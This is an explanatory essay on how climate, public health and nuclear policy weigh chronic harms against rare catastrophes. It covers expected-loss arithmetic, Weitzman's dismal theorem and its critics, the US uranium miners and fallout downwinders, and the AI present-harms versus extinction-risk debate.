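# Precedents for balancing chronic harms against tail risks in climate, public health and nuclear policy

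## What is being balanced, and why do people in AI look to older fields?

Governments protect people against harms of very different kinds, and they do it with limited money and staff. Some damage recurs year after year at a roughly known rate. A health ministry can predict fairly well how many people malaria, road crashes or dirty air will kill next year, and damage of this sort is a chronic harm. A tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one, with a probability that is low or that nobody knows well, such as a reactor meltdown or a new pandemic. The word "tail" comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where common outcomes form a hump and rare, extreme ones form a thin strip at the edge. (A "fat" tail thins out only slowly, which matters a good deal for the arithmetic.)

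Policymakers in three fields have had to divide resources between chronic harms and tail risks for decades. In nuclear policy, governments weigh small radiation doses to workers and nearby residents against the chance of a meltdown or a nuclear war. Public health agencies split their budgets between diseases that kill every year and epidemics that have not begun. Climate policy deals with both the damage warming already does and the chance of warming far worse than forecasters expect. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) look to these fields because they face a similar argument over whether to concentrate on the harm AI systems do now or on the catastrophe more capable systems might cause.

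### Putting the two on one scale

A hypothetical town illustrates the terms. Its 20,000 people live below an old dam. Smoke from their wood stoves kills ten of them every year. The dam has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill half the town.

Expected annual loss is the loss from an event multiplied by its probability per year. For the dam that is 10,000 deaths times one in 1,000, or ten deaths a year, the same as the toll from the smoke. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ranks American counties by a version of this figure for 18 natural hazards. The formula in FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies three factors: exposure (the people or property in the way), annualized frequency, and historic loss ratio (the share of what is exposed that such an event destroys). For the town, that is 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.5. FEMA can fill in the formula for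 floods because many have occurred. This dam has never failed, so an engineer has to estimate how often it would, and an error of a factor of ten would change the expected loss from ten deaths a year to one or a hundred. Ten deaths a year is also only an average, since the dam would kill nobody in almost every year and 10,000 people in the year it failed. The formula does not settle whether an official should treat that as equal to ten deaths from smoke every winter.

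Agencies compare deaths with building costs by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Across the group, that cut prevents one death. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Nobody in the example offers $10 million to save a particular person, and EPA has proposed a different name because the current one sounds like a price on a person.

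The figure varies by agency and year. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million. The US Department of Transportation adjusts its figure for prices and incomes, and its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the 2025 figure, the smoke and the dam each cost the town $142 million a year. EPA uses such sums in a benefit-cost test, which a policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs. As the agency acknowledges, the test doesn't consider who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. The totals are the same whether the families with smoky stoves are poor and the ones nearest the dam are rich, or the other way round.

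Agencies do not always include chronic harms in their cost-benefit calculations either. In January 2026 EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, a change first set out in a rule for power plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said the estimates were too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that EPA would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026). Uncertainty is the usual objection to counting tail risks, but here officials cited it as a reason to drop the dollar value of one of the most thoroughly studied chronic harms.

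Opportunity cost is what the same money or effort would have achieved in its best other use. Say the town council has $20 million. New stoves would prevent eight of the ten smoke deaths each year. Work on the dam would halve its chance of failing, preventing five deaths a year on average. The opportunity cost of the dam work is therefore the eight lives a year that new stoves would have saved. The stoves are the better choice on these numbers, but even if the numbers were closer, the council would find it easier to show results from the stoves. After thirty years, it could point to about 240 fewer deaths if it had bought stoves, but probably to none if it had strengthened the dam, because the dam had about a 97% chance of standing that long without any work.

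A count of deaths gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five, and it leaves out illness. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) accounts for both age at death and illness. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. The World Health Organization's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) calculates a disease's total by adding the years of life lost to early death and the years of healthy life lost to disability. Someone who dies at 60 instead of 80 loses 20 years of life. Five people who each spend a year with an illness that takes away a fifth of their health lose one year of healthy life between them. Our World in Data's *Burden of disease* explains that health officials can use DALYs to compare measles or drowning, which kill but cause little disability, with cataract, which blinds people without killing them.

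The choice of unit can change the ranking. If the smoke mostly kills old people, who lose ten years each, and a flood would kill people of all ages, who would lose forty on average, then the smoke accounts for 100 DALYs a year from early deaths and the dam for 400, although the expected deaths are equal. Bronchitis among the survivors would close some of that gap. But published tables of disease burden cover only people who have died or fallen ill, so a pandemic that has not begun adds nothing to them. A tail risk enters the comparison only when somebody multiplies its harm by a probability. Chronic harms leave a record, but being roughly known does not make them fixed. By WHO's figures, DALYs from communicable diseases such as HIV/AIDS and diarrhoeal diseases have fallen by more than half since 2000, while those from diabetes and Alzheimer's disease more than doubled by 2021.

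Several nuclear cases also rely on the linear no-threshold model. ICRPaedia's *Linear-non-threshold model* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, defines it as the assumption that, at low levels, any radiation dose above zero raises the risk of cancer or heritable disease in proportion to the dose.

### Three ways a chronic harm and a tail risk can be related

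The council had to choose between stoves and the dam because the two problems were unrelated but had to be paid for from the same budget. Other pairs of harms are more closely connected, and how they are connected determines how much one has to be balanced against the other.

Coal plants give off fine particles, which damage the hearts and lungs of people who breathe them today, and carbon dioxide, which warms the climate and adds to the chance of an extreme outcome later. Burning less coal reduces both, so an official who cares only about lungs and one who cares only about the climate in 2100 can vote for the same measure. The complaint that one problem distracts from the other has little force here. However, two harms with a common source do not always have a common remedy. A filter on the chimney catches most of the particles but lets the carbon dioxide through.

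Adaptation and emission cuts are competing remedies for harms with the same source. Greenhouse gases cause both the flooding that a coastal town suffers now and the risk of much worse warming. A sea wall is a form of adaptation, which reduces the damage from warming, while a wind farm is a form of mitigation, which cuts emissions. Neither addresses both problems, and money spent on one is not available for the other. They also benefit different people, because the wall protects whoever lives behind it, while the emission cut helps everyone a little, mostly decades later. People may therefore agree entirely about the science and still disagree about how to divide the money.

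Malaria and pandemics are separate threats that draw on the same budgets. Mosquitoes spread the malaria parasite, while the next pandemic may come from a virus that nobody has identified yet, so bed nets and mask stockpiles each help with only one of the two. Some spending, such as on a good laboratory, serves both, but mostly they compete only because the same ministries and donors pay for them. How much they compete therefore depends on where the money comes from. Malaria programmes lose nothing if a donor raises new money for pandemics, but they lose the full amount if the donor moves it from their budget. To find out which happened, one has to trace the funding rather than study the diseases.

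### The argument over AI

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so AI was compared with older fields from the start. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the one before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists had begun to discuss what they might build. He argued for setting up institutions early so that AI would not catch the world off guard as COVID-19 had. The centre also wrote that the harms AI already causes need attention, though the signed statement does not mention them.

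Many researchers who study those harms objected. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said that privacy, bias and environmental damage deserve the attention because they are actually happening. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this objection the Distraction Argument. On this view, focusing on improbable catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalized communities. In effect, this treats AI's present harms and possible catastrophes as drawing on a shared budget, as malaria and pandemics do.

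That August, two of the volunteers who had gathered signatures for the statement, Brauner and Chan (2023), replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have the same root causes. One is that engineers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend. A health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so it discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly and with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan argued that independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more money for safety research would help with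 both kinds of harm. They compared this to climate policy, in which governments have to face air pollution and today's disasters as well as prevent worse weather later.

That makes AI look more like coal. But the chimney filter is a reason for caution, and Brauner and Chan concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary and topics of papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers deal mainly with bias, fairness and the effects of AI on work and the environment, while the safety papers deal with catastrophic risks, hidden "backdoors" in models and methods for examining a model's inner workings. The comparison also found overlaps in the risks the two fields study and the remedies they propose, so some measures probably do address both kinds of harm, as Brauner and Chan argue,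 but a fair amount of the work does not.

We have a little direct evidence on whether existential risk distracts people from current harms. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, people who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't test the version about budgets, because readers' worries after an experiment are quite different from what a ministry or a foundation funds over ten years.

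Neither side has changed its position since. In October 2026, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued for the first position in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. Gebru considers the claims of existential risk overblown and says company leaders advertise their products as superintelligent when they should be answering for faulty and unreliable ones. They also lobby to regulate themselves, in Gebru's view, so that existing laws will not make them liable. Gebru calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control over the rules that should restrain it.

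Two days later Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that waiting for proof is the real danger. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he disclaimed any precision and offered the number as a sign of how much remains unresolved. He called for a pause in development now because he thinks the basic disagreements about AI will probably outlast the time left to change course. A 50% chance is hardly a tail risk in the ordinary sense, and the term applies only because the probability is so poorly known. Gebru and Irving therefore disagree first about how large the danger is, which no rule for dividing a budget can settle.

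The dispute is also about how institutions behave. People disagree about whether spending to prevent a feared catastrophe takes money away from people who are already suffering, and whether governments that wait for certainty act too late. The older fields have decades of budgets, death counts and compensation claims that anyone can check for evidence on these questions, and AI mostly lacks such records. Whether AI resembles those fields closely enough for the answers to apply is a separate question.

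## How much should a rare catastrophe count against losses that happen every year?

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people every year, while a second threat has a 1% chance each year of killing 10 million and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year. Over a century the disease kills 10 million people. The second threat has about a 37% chance of killing nobody in that time, a 37% chance of striking once, and a 26% chance of striking twice or more.

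The average leaves out important differences. Hospitals that cope with 100,000 dying patients a year would be overwhelmed by a hundred times as many, and survivors of the larger disaster would also lose many of the people who grow their food and run their power stations. Some of that damage may be irreversible. A health ministry can use each year's figures to check whether its programme against the disease is working and change it if not, but a society that collapses may never get the chance to correct its policies.

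The 1% is also doubtful. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the yearly chance is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 10%. The average is 1.09%, close to the original figure, and more than nine-tenths of the expected deaths come from the case the analyst considers unlikely. A century without a disaster would all but rule out the 10% figure, but it would be unsurprising if the yearly chance were either 1% or 0.1%.

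### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how far this kind of doubt can go. His "dismal theorem" starts from a formula that economists often use for well-being:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

C is consumption, U is the well-being (or utility) people get from it, and η (eta) measures how strongly they dislike risk. The theorem depends on marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, which in this formula is C^(−η). With η at 2, a common choice, someone whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much as before. At a hundredth of their old consumption, they value it 10,000 times as much, and this value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

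Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and writes y for the natural logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. A y of zero means no change, and a large negative y means ruin. He then asks how much people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in that future:

E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

The term e^(−ηy) is marginal utility rewritten in terms of y, and f(y) is the probability density of each outcome. The integral sums their product over all outcomes, and β discounts the total for the delay.

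If y follows a bell curve of known width, the sum is finite, because the curve's tail thins out faster than marginal utility rises. But nobody knows the width, so an analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of observations and then average over all the widths consistent with the evidence, including some very large ones. The averaging turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Far from the middle, its density falls only in proportion to |y|^−(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of prior knowledge.

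In the tail, marginal utility grows exponentially while probability shrinks as a power of y. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the probability-weighted sum of marginal utility is infinite. More data raises n and moves the point where the exponential overtakes the power further out, but the sum remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

Taken literally, the result means society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman did not recommend that, but he argued that analysts who leave out the tail before weighing costs and benefits have to justify doing so, since the part they discard may matter more than anything they keep.

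The infinity comes from consumption levels so low that everyone would already have starved. With η at 2 and n+k at 20, the product of marginal utility and tail probability keeps shrinking as consumption falls, and starts to grow only when consumption drops below about 1/22,000 of today's level.

### What happens when losses are capped

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that Weitzman's theorem requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, as well as a sufficiently fat tail. He gave the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, we should pay that sum however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

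Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, worked out what a limit on marginal utility does. In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1+T) of its original level, so ten degrees destroys 91% of it. He compares two distributions for T that both put the chance of at least 4.5°C at about 10%. They differ further out: the chance of 10°C or more is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these values for expected marginal utility, which determines how much a small cut in warming is worth:

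| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| no limit | 13.0 | infinite |

If warming is capped at 10°C, the fat-tailed figure falls from infinity to 12.8, barely more than the thin-tailed one. With a lower cap, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat tail because it puts more probability on moderately bad warming. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself.

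But the table also supports Weitzman. Moving the cap from 10°C to 20°C hardly changes the thin-tailed value but raises the fat-tailed one by about 60%, and nobody has data on where the cap belongs. Weitzman's own model had a cap, in the form of a floor under consumption, and under his theorem the answer grows without limit as the floor is lowered. He tied the floor to a "value of statistical civilisation", by analogy with the value of a statistical life. This gives finite answers, but not ones a finance minister could use. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of losing it. If it is worth 100 times, they should give up 33%.

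Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and commodity price swings. For the disasters as a whole, η would have to exceed about 5 to make the expected loss infinite, and Pindyck puts the usual range at 1.5 to 4. For falls of more than 70%, however, the threshold drops to about 3.4, which is within that range. The very worst observations all come from Liberia, so there is little evidence for this lower threshold. The evidence is also limited to countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid.

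The two also disagreed about the climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of 22 studies, added a rough allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, and estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C. Nordhaus objected that combining independent studies should narrow the range. Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He replied that most of the studies were rival models rather than repeated measurements of one thing, and that even a 2% chance would be disturbing. He added that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own model. If that function is unreliable in extreme cases, the model's reassuring results also depend on an arbitrary choice.

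Climate scientists have since narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The studies Weitzman used gave 2 to 4.5°C, while *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025), a review of climate-economy models, cites 2.5 to 4°C. His tail figures now look dated, but extreme outcomes can still matter a great deal, even when expected values are finite. One model in the review keeps them finite by limiting the size of its economic shocks. Adding five climate tipping points that can set each other off still raised its estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

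### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck also pointed out that a society willing to pay 10% of its income to avert a climate catastrophe cannot pay as much to avert each of eleven other threats of the same size, because the total would be 120% of its income. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out what it should do instead.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a known future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. Averting either costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the later date. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better.

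| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People in this example would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other still threatens. Each project costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But after paying for the first project people are poorer, and they would give up only 33% of what remains for the second, so they do best by averting one catastrophe and living with the other.

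The background threat can also have the opposite effect and raise the amount people would pay to avert a catastrophe. In the example, they would pay 40% to avert it, but only 33% if it were the only threat. A second threat makes the future poorer, which makes whatever can be saved of it more valuable. An analyst who studies a single catastrophe can therefore misjudge the benefit of averting it as well as its affordability.

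Policymakers have to compare every combination of threats, because averting them in order of seriousness can give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes where averting the first has by far the highest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to avert only the other two. They also compared combinations of seven threats, using rough figures: a "mega-virus", climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefit of averting each threat exceeded the cost, but with η at 2, society should still leave climate change and earthquakes alone. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

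I would be a mistake to read those lists as advice.

The estimates for floods, storms and earthquakes draw on plentiful records, while those for nuclear terrorism rest on a few authors' subjective judgements. The problem also becomes less serious when projects are small relative to the whole economy and there are not too many of them. The ordinary test therefore works for a town choosing between stoves and a dam, but not for deciding whether the world should spend several per cent of its income on each of seven threats.

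### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without using any of these methods. They also set aside longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, because it could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. They count only American lives and value them as US agencies already do.

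"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses published estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The paper proposes measures including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes that they would lower the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

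Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut in risk saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate more realistic, and with those assumptions the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

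The result of that multiplication depends on the cut of 0.1 percentage points, not on the 1.85% total, and the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. If the risk really is 1.85%, the measures have to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the risk is ten times lower, they have to remove a third, and if it is thirty times lower, nearly all of it. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three. Without it, the decade's risk falls to about 0.8%, and the measures have to remove about 8% of that. The argument can therefore hold even if the probabilities are badly wrong, provided the measures work. Shulman and Thornley judge it plausible that the measures would work, but there is no record to check that judgement against.

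The result also depends on the value placed on life. American researchers often judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley consider this figure outdated and use $100,000, which puts the benefit at $412 billion, just above the package's $400 billion cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package would fail unless it cut the risk by more than 0.1 points. The package therefore easily meets the standard for transport safety but may not meet a common standard for treating chronic disease. Even if it passes, spending the same money elsewhere might save more lives.

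Their argument about pandemics needs less guesswork. Epidemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts that pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. The once-a-century rate is uncertain because it rests on so few events, but it is based on observation.

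### Deciding without a single expected value

When nobody trusts the probabilities, officials can use rules that don't require them to calculate a single figure for expected loss. The most familiar is a numerical safety target. A regulator might require that a dam fail no more than once in 10,000 years on average, and reactor regulators set similar goals. The regulator then doesn't have to put a price on the disaster, but an engineer still has to estimate how often the dam would fail, which is the estimate nobody trusts. A target that ignores cost also sets no limit on how much can be spent to meet it.

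Planners also use targets to decide which risks to ignore. Nordhaus describes a building code that prepares for any earthquake with at least a 1% chance per year and disregards rarer ones. He suggests testing the cut-off by repeating the analysis at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance from the fault stays near 100 metres, the cut-off does no harm. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the code depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Weitzman complained that analysts in climate economics treated small, uncertain probabilities as exactly zero without making such a check.

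Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Take the town from the previous section, where new stoves would save eight lives a year and work on the dam would halve its chance of failing. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the dam work saves half a life a year on average. At 1 in 1,000 it saves five, and at 1 in 100 it saves fifty. The greatest regret is therefore 42 lives a year for the stoves and 7.5 for the dam, so the rule favours the dam, although the stoves save more lives in two of the three cases. If the engineers' most pessimistic figure were 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 100, the greatest regret from buying stoves would fall to 4.5 lives a year, and the rule would favour the stoves. The rule needs no probabilities for the three cases, but whoever chooses the cases has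 great influence over the result.

Precaution is the third approach, and it works badly as a general rule because almost every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A narrower version applies only where the harm could be catastrophic and hard to reverse. Weitzman calls his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but would apply it case by case, according to how much we know and whether anything limits the damage. Asteroids could be as destructive as extreme warming, but astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. Weitzman put the chance of a very large impact within two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of his figure for a climate cataclysm, so he saw less reason for extra caution about asteroids. He had no answer for cases where the remedy also has a fat tail, and gave nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as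 examples.

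## What happened to the people harmed by making and testing nuclear weapons?

The American nuclear weapons programme is an early case of a government accepting a chronic harm to reduce a tail risk. The tail risk was a Soviet nuclear attack, whose probability nobody could reliably estimate. The chronic harm was additional cancer and lung disease among people who mined the uranium, lived under the fallout or stood near the explosions. The United States exploded 101 atomic bombs in the open air on its own mainland, one in New Mexico in July 1945 and the rest in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). It carried out another 106 tests in the Pacific.

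### Uranium miners

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that decays within days into solid particles. These stick to the lungs and emit alpha radiation, which damages the tissue and can lead to cancer, as *Once Upon a Mine* explains. Radon disperses in the open but builds up in unventilated mines.

*Uranium is in my body* (Spieldoch, 1996) reports that the federal government was the only buyer of uranium for defence from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. Much of the ore came from the Navajo Nation, a reservation in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. George Tutt, a former miner, recalled that the men felt lucky because they could walk to the mine, while the railroad jobs were as far away as Denver. Nobody told them how the work might later affect them. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes how Howard Billiman came home to his family in Sawmill, Arizona, in clothes covered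 with yellow dust, and his children ran to hug him.

Specialists already knew of the danger to miners. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, researchers had found by 1879 that 75% of the miners in Germany's Ore Mountains died of lung cancer, and the German government was compensating miners by 1932. The US Public Health Service began studying American miners in 1950. To get access to the mines, it agreed with the owners not to tell the miners what it suspected. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme and bought the ore, maintained that it had no authority over conditions underground. The federal government set no enforceable limit on miners' exposure to radon until the late 1960s.

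The Public Health Service study covers 4,137 men who worked in a uranium mine for at least a month and had at least one medical examination between 1950 and 1960. *Updated cancer mortality among uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau* (Schubauer-Berigan, Bertke and colleagues, 2025) found that 695 of them had died of lung cancer by 2016, more than four times the expected number. At the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing the more than 500 extra deaths would have been worth over $7 billion.

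The uranium miners' higher risk of lung cancer lasted for decades. Between 1991 and 2005, white miners in the group still died of lung cancer at 3.99 times the regional rate and American Indian miners at 3.27 times, according to *Radon Exposure and Mortality Among White and American Indian Uranium Miners* (2009). An earlier follow-up of the 757 Navajo men in the study found 3.3 times the expected deaths from lung cancer and 2.6 times those from tuberculosis (Roscoe, Deddens and colleagues, *Mortality among Navajo uranium miners*, 1995).

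Smoking cannot explain these lung cancer deaths, because few Navajo miners smoked much and the risk rose with radon even among men who never smoked. *Radon exposure and lung cancer*, a review, gives the figures for never-smokers. The unit of exposure is the working level month, a month of workdays in air containing a set concentration of radon's decay products.

| Exposure in working level months | Lung cancer deaths, never-smokers | Ratio to expected deaths |
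|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 120 to 400 | 9 | 0.87 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Over 1,000 | 43 | 6.3 |

The first ratio is probably so low because the comparison population included smokers. After adjustment for age and similar differences, the most heavily exposed group died of lung cancer at about 29 times the rate of the least exposed. The least exposed group had only two deaths, so that figure could be anywhere from 7 to 120, but the rate was clearly higher in the most exposed group. Nearly half of the 76 men were American Indians.

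### Downwinders and soldiers

Downwinders are people who lived where fallout from nuclear tests landed. Fallout on the ground and on roofs exposed them to radiation from outside the body. Fallout also contained iodine-131, which cows ate with the grass and passed into their milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, so it received most of the dose. Children received higher doses than adults because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so families, if warned, could have avoided much of the dose by using powdered or stored milk for a few weeks after each test.

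In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published estimates of the thyroid dose from the Nevada tests for every county in the mainland United States. Its scientists calculated that these doses would cause about 49,000 additional thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of the people exposed, with a plausible range of 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because nobody measured most of the doses and experts dispute how much harm small doses do. Most thyroid cancer is treatable, so far fewer people would die. People near the test site received the highest doses, but most of the cancers would occur elsewhere because more people lived there.

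Some direct evidence also comes from examinations of 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests. University of Utah researchers found 19 thyroid tumours, eight of them cancers, and the risk of a tumour rose with the estimated dose.

The "atomic veterans" took part in the tests. The Army put soldiers in trenches a few miles from explosions and then marched them towards the blast site to learn how troops would behave in a nuclear war. Aircrews flew through the mushroom clouds to collect samples, and sailors scrubbed contaminated ships.

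The evidence of harm is weaker for veterans than for miners. Government researchers found nine cases of leukaemia among about 3,200 men at a 1957 test named Smoky, compared with an expected 3.5 or so. However, they had chosen Smoky because one of its veterans had leukaemia and blamed the test, which made them more likely to find a cluster. A much larger study by the Institute of Medicine in 2000 compared some 70,000 test participants with similar servicemen who had not attended tests. Overall death rates were about the same. Leukaemia deaths were 14% more common among the participants, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

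### How fear of a Soviet attack justified the exposure

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to test new designs faster than it could in the Pacific, so it opened the Nevada site in January 1951. At a 1955 meeting, commissioner Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests." In 1957 the commission told nearby residents in a booklet not to worry about fallout.

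One could defend the tests on expected losses, but the defence depends on how much testing lowered the chance of nuclear war, which nobody can check. The catastrophe-prevention package in the previous section has the same problem. If a nuclear war would have killed 50 million Americans and testing lowered the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, testing saved 50,000 lives on average, more than the deaths implied by the studies above. Nobody knew whether it lowered the chance by that much, or at all, and assuming a large enough reduction could justify almost any level of exposure.

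But even a generous answer wouldn't have justified what the commission did. The country did not have to choose between having nuclear weapons and protecting the miners, because fans would have cleared much of the radon from the mines while the ore kept coming. Nor did a warning about milk require the commission to cancel a test. The relevant comparison was between a weapons programme with these precautions and the same programme without them. Officials used the danger of war to justify the tests and then extended the justification to the silence around them, partly because they feared that public alarm would force the tests to stop. (Alarm over fallout did eventually help to produce the test-ban treaty of 1963.)

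Secrecy also prevented people from protecting themselves or correcting the policy. A miner who didn't know about radon could not demand ventilation or look for other work. Many atomic veterans had sworn never to discuss the tests, and some spent decades unable to tell a doctor where they had been before Congress released them from their oaths in 1996.

### From lawsuits to fixed payments

Nearly 1,200 downwinders and their relatives sued the government in *Allen v. United States*. The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, considered 24 representative cases and in 1984 ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of them, finding that officials had negligently failed to warn people and monitor their exposure. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence, but it exempts "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement. The court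 ruled that the commission's safety decisions were exempt, without finding that the fallout was harmless. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

Navajo miners had already lost a similar suit on the same ground in 1985. The government thus used its reasons for exposing people as part of its legal defence against paying them. Soldiers could not sue either, because a 1950 Supreme Court ruling barred claims for injuries connected with military service.

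Congress created another route to compensation with the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990, last amended in 2025). In it, Congress apologised and acknowledged that the health of people exposed to the tests "was put at risk to serve the national security interests of the United States". The original payments, which the law calls "partial restitution", were $50,000 for a downwinder, $75,000 for a test participant and $100,000 for a miner.

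Claimants do not have to show that radiation caused their disease. Downwinders generally have to document that they spent at least a year in a listed area during the testing period and later developed a listed cancer. Miners qualify if they worked for a year, or had 40 working level months of exposure, and later developed lung cancer or another listed lung or kidney disease. Officials must resolve reasonable doubt in the claimant's favour. In return, anyone who accepts a payment gives up all other claims against the government over the same exposure.

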